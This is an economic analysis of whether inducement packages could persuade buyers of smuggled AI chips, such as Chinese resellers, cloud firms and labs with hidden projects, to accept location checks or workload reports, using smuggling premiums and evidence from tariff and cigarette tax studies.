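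Some researchers doubt that price matters this much. wiiw, an economic research institute in Vienna, compared cigarette tax increases with changes in the illicit market across EU countries and found no clear pattern. The illicit share fell in Romania and Latvia while taxes rose, and grew in Greece while the tax fell in real terms. Tax Foundation, an American think tank, puts the average share of smuggled cigarettes from 2021 to 2024 at 2 per cent in Bulgaria and 38.5 per cent in France, a difference too wide for tax alone to explain. Prieger and Kulick reply that richer countries have both higher prices and less smuggling, which hides the effect of a tax increase within one country. Their argument is sound, but they disclose in the working-paper version (Prieger and Kulick 2016) that the work was funded through a contract with the tobacco company Altria.

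An $11,000 spread is a reasonable middle value for buyers who gain from evasion, though chips may differ from the imports Fisman and Wei studied. The highest tax in their data was 104 per cent of a product's value, while the November premium was about 440 per cent of the chip's price. Importers mostly evaded tax by mislabelling goods or understating their value. Fisman and Wei found no clear sign that importers hid quantities overall, and a location check counts quantities.

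The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fisman and Wei found that evasion responded little to taxes below about 34 per cent, then rose steeply and flattened above 42 per cent. They suggest that evasion has a fixed cost, which makes it worthwhile only above some threshold. A chip smuggler also has fixed costs, such as a shell company and false papers, but can spread them over a large order. A smooth curve also describes millions of smokers better than a few dozen resellers, some of whom may follow the same patron or be scared off by the same arrest.

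For honest firms, *s* must be much smaller because their monitoring costs differ by hundreds or a few thousand dollars. A guess of $1,000 is adequate for location checks.

### The share of buyers and the share of worrying compute

Suppose a government offers the largest package of inducements to an invented market of 200 buyers in exchange for a location check. Of the 109,000 chips, 28,000 count as worrying compute because they are bound for China or for a hidden project.

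| Kind of buyer | Buyers | Chips in total | Accept without the package | Accept with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and small firms | 100 | 5,000 | 14% | 100% |
| Allied cloud firms | 60 | 60,000 | 38% | 100% |
| Honest Southeast Asian cloud firms | 32 | 16,000 | 38% | 100% |
| Resellers to China | 5 | 25,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Laboratories with a hidden project | 3 | 3,000 | 38% | 100% |

About 50 buyers accept without the package and 195 accept with it, so it changes the decision of about 72 per cent of the buyers. It has no effect on the worrying compute, because the resellers refuse and the laboratories accept knowing that a location check does not reveal what they are running. The package would be worth about $2.1 billion to the buyers who took it.

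A workload report would threaten the hidden projects, but most honest buyers would accept it in exchange for the package. If the laboratories needed licences and therefore qualified for the full $39,000, about one in ten would give up its project. That would bring the government about 300 of the 28,000 worrying chips, or 1 per cent.

The two shares differ because a higher *h* makes compute more worrying and its owner harder to persuade. Honest buyers have an *h* of zero, so almost any package persuades them, and there are many of them. The worrying chips belong to a few large buyers whose *R* is far above the package. A government that counted signatures would therefore report success even though the owners of the worrying chips had not signed.

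Chinese companies with ordinary aims would complicate the calculation, because the benefit of monitoring their chips depends on what one is worried about. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 480,000 H100-equivalents into China in 2025. If half went to such companies, and licensed B300s replaced all of those chips, 240,000 H100-equivalents would come under monitoring. That would solve a large share of the problem for someone worried about secret military projects. It would not reduce China's total computing power, though, and more chips would probably follow.

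### Which input changes the answer

| Buyer | Result on middle figures | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Allied cloud firm, location check | Accepts | No input within its range |
| Allied cloud firm, workload report | Accepts | High costs for both lost output and secrets |
| Brazilian university | Accepts | No input within its range |
| Southeast Asian reseller | Refuses | A premium below about $100,000, or less than a third of the premium reaching him |
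| Chinese AI company | Accepts, if allowed | Refusal by Washington or Beijing, or many old smuggled chips |
| Laboratory with a hidden project | Refuses | A project worth less than about $36,000 per chip |

The allied firm's decision on workload reports is fairly robust. Raising lost output from its middle value of $800 to $5,100 would bring *R* to about $7,200, and raising the cost of exposed secrets from $350 to $5,800 would bring it to about $8,400. Both totals are below the middle package of $10,750. The two increases together would bring *R* to about $12,700, so a laboratory that trains models and guards its methods would refuse. If the firm could get only the longer warranty, either increase alone would be enough to make it refuse.

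The reseller's answer depends on the premium, which has changed a lot within a year. At a premium of $100,000, a server would sell in China for about $1.35 million. The *Financial Times* found prices of about $1.1 million in June 2026. At the June price, his *R* would have been about $8,000, and with a spread of $11,000 the largest package would have raised the share of resellers who accept from about a third to more than 90 per cent. By September, prices were too high for the package to have that effect. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志), reports quotations in Shenzhen above 15 million yuan that month and above 17 million (about $2.5 million) on 10 October.

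Even the highest estimate of the smuggler's costs, $61,000, leaves *R* near $219,000, so those costs cannot change the result. Under the earlier assumptions about fines, being caught would cost a reseller about $512,000 per chip. Enforcement would have to raise the chance of being caught by about 40 percentage points before he would accept the largest package.

The share of the premium that reaches the reseller is a more promising unknown. The calculation assumes he keeps all $306,000, but the chips are resold several times before anyone in Shenzhen pays that premium. If he received less than a third of it, the largest package would exceed his *R*. In Taiwan, the accused group allegedly made $35,500 per chip when the reported premium was at most $88,000, so its share would have been at least 40 per cent.

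One middleman in the Caijing article asked his backer for 5,000 USDT (a digital currency pegged to the dollar) per server, or about $625 per chip. After two months he had not closed a sale. Small brokers therefore seem to take very little, but the people who hold the chips could be taking a great deal, and the exporter may be someone else.

For the Chinese company, a fall in the smuggled price would make the offer less valuable but would not change the decision, because *R* is already negative on the middle figures. Old smuggled chips matter more, because if the company held four for every new chip it bought, a 21 per cent chance of losing them would outweigh the saving. A company that has relied on smugglers for years might therefore refuse an offer that a new company would accept.

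### Which data would narrow the ranges

Invoices and bank records from the Taiwanese and Supermicro cases could show how much an exporter receives when a chip sells in China. That figure would improve the estimate most, because the reseller's *R* could be anywhere from near zero to $245,000, depending on his share. Prosecutors may already have the records.

Monthly trade figures would help estimate how diversion responds to price. An analyst could repeat Fisman and Wei's comparison each month for servers shipped from Malaysia to China, where the two countries' records already differ by $3.2 billion. Comparing that gap with the premium, which rose more than thirtyfold in a year, would give a range for chips to replace the one borrowed from tariffs and cigarettes. It would not cover smuggling that avoids customs altogether.

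Completed sales would be better evidence than quoted prices. One Shenzhen trader told the *Washington Post*, according to The Insider, that a B300 server had cost $2 million two months earlier, and that demand would become very low above some price. If buyers are already refusing to pay $3 million, the true premium is smaller than $306,000.

Nobody knows who holds most of the smuggled chips. Sampling a few thousand of them, perhaps from warranty records and repair workshops, would show how much of the worrying compute belongs to buyers who would respond to an offer of lawful access.

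More precise figures for location checks would be nearly useless, because every value in the current range leads to the same decision. A trial of workload reports would be much more useful, because the estimates for them range from $530 to $15,900. For the trial, Nvidia could offer a few cloud firms different discounts for accepting a meter and see which ones agree.
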